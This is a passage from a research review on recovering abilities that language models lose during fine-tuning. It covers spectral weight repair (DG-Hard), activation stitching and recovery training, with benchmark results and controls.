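Another way to recover an ability is to undo part of the change that training made to the weights. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) describes a method called DG-Hard that needs only the original and fine-tuned weights, with no data or further training. For each weight matrix, it splits the difference between the two versions into components by singular value. Abro and Tahir regard the few large components as serving the new task and the many small ones as noise left over from training.

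DG-Hard keeps a component of the change only if its singular value exceeds a threshold from random matrix theory. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median singular value. In one matrix of a Llama model, only 30 of 3,072 components survived. The repaired matrix is the original plus the surviving components. The formula determines how much of the change to undo, so developers don't have to choose a strength.

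Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points, 55 rose by at least three, and the other 41 changed by less than three. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions reduced its GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%.

A repair method could undo all this damage by restoring the original model, but that would also undo everything useful. Abro and Tahir therefore score the two effects separately:

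damage repaired = (repaired score − fine-tuned score) / (original score − fine-tuned score)

gain kept = (repaired score − original score) / (fine-tuned score − original score)

Suppose fine-tuning lowers one score from 80 to 60 and raises another from 50 to 60. If the repaired model scores 75 and 53, it has repaired 75% of the damage and kept 30% of the gain. Restoring the original model would repair all of the damage and keep none of the gain. The combined score also covers performance on the new task and on benchmarks that fine-tuning had not affected. It uses harmonic means, so a method that keeps none of the gains scores zero however much damage it repairs.

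| Method | Damage repaired (%) | Gains on other benchmarks kept (%) | New task kept (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| WiSE-FT (averages the old and new weights) | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 | 76.4 |
| FAPM (removes selected weight changes) | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 | 0.0 |

In the worst case, DG-Hard recovered 88% of the loss, bringing the GSM8K score to about 82%. But the small components it removes can't be pure noise, because without them the models also lost more than a quarter of their gains on other benchmarks. DG-Hard's advantage over simple averaging (WiSE-FT) also depended on the model. On a per-model score, DG-Hard won six of the seven comparisons for Qwen, while WiSE-FT won four of the seven for Llama and tied two.

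The evidence about factual knowledge is limited. Only five of the 30 damaged scores were on MMLU, TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, and almost every method restored those completely.

DG-Hard also can't show that the fine-tuned model still had the lost abilities. It removes changes by restoring the original weights, which may supply those abilities themselves. The same is true of the experiment in which Ye and colleagues reset weights. The results do show that much of the damage can be separated from what the model learned for its new task.

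### Activations from an earlier version

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, used activation stitching, which restores old activations instead of old weights. They ran the same prompt through a fine-tuned model and an earlier version of it. At one layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the earlier version's, and the remaining fine-tuned layers completed the answer.

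After stitching, the fine-tuned models generally went back towards their earlier behaviour, and most still wrote fluent text. The earlier behaviour was often worse in this case, and stitching removed almost half of the models' correct answers on TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. Stitching was useful when fine-tuning had done harm. In models with emergent misalignment from bad medical advice, stitching at suitable layers removed most of the general misalignment but left some of the narrow medical behaviour.

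The later layers can evidently still process the old representations, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly adds a wrapper. But this doesn't show that the fine-tuned model could produce those representations without help. In Sharma and Trivedi's unlearning experiments, stitching raised scores on the unlearned subject, but they note that the original model may have supplied the missing knowledge. A separate test that used only an unlearned model recovered some of the lost performance, so some of the knowledge had probably survived.

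### Recovered or taught again?

Recovery training avoids this problem because it uses the damaged model's own weights and activations. However, further training might teach the model the answer again instead of recovering it. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) includes controls for this possibility.

Sheikh trained copies of Qwen3.5 9B with LoRA on mathematics solutions that the model had written itself. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. Further training of the same LoRA weights on everyday instructions did not lower the second copy's score. The first copy's score fell to 86.0% after a realistic amount of this training, and to 59.3% after a short stress test at three times the learning rate. A third copy was trained on the same 579 problems just as often but with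 a new solution each time, and its score did not fall. Repeating the same solutions had therefore made the ability fragile, though the scores before the later training did not show this.

Replay gave some protection. The first copy kept 91.5% accuracy, instead of 59.3%, when its original solutions replaced 6.25% of the examples in the stress test.

Sheikh then tried to recover the ability without training. Adding the word "Wait" when the damaged copy stopped too early recovered 41% of its extra loss, and preventing it from ending before its reasoning was complete recovered 43%. These results met the criterion Sheikh had set in advance for calling the ability lost. But five training updates on new mathematics solutions closed 98% of the gap to the unharmed copy.

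To check whether these updates had taught mathematics, Sheikh replaced the solutions with the original model's responses to general chat prompts, which showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates again closed 98% of the gap, which is good evidence that the ability had survived. Sheikh also gave the unharmed copy the same training on mathematics solutions, and it hardly improved. This second check is less informative because the copy already solved about 95% of the problems.

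These results concern a skill the model had before Sheikh trained it, and they may not carry over to facts. A model that has stopped reasoning step by step can relearn to do so from examples on any subject. Interference between facts could do a different kind of damage. If training on invented places has changed the model's answer for Milan from Italy to Greece, training on the question format may not change it back.

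One advantage of using facts for this kind of test is that many are arbitrary. A model can't work out the identifier of one biological term from those of others, so a developer could train it on some of the facts it has lost and test it on the rest. The developer could also test facts the model never knew as a comparison, because some correct answers appear without being taught, as they did in the experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi. If the model recovered lost facts much more often than it began answering correctly about unknown ones, it must have kept some trace of the lost facts.

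Failure to recover a fact would be harder to interpret, because the fact may be gone or the test may have used the wrong method to retrieve it. Sheikh's attempts to recover an ability without training restored less than half of it, even though it was almost entirely intact.
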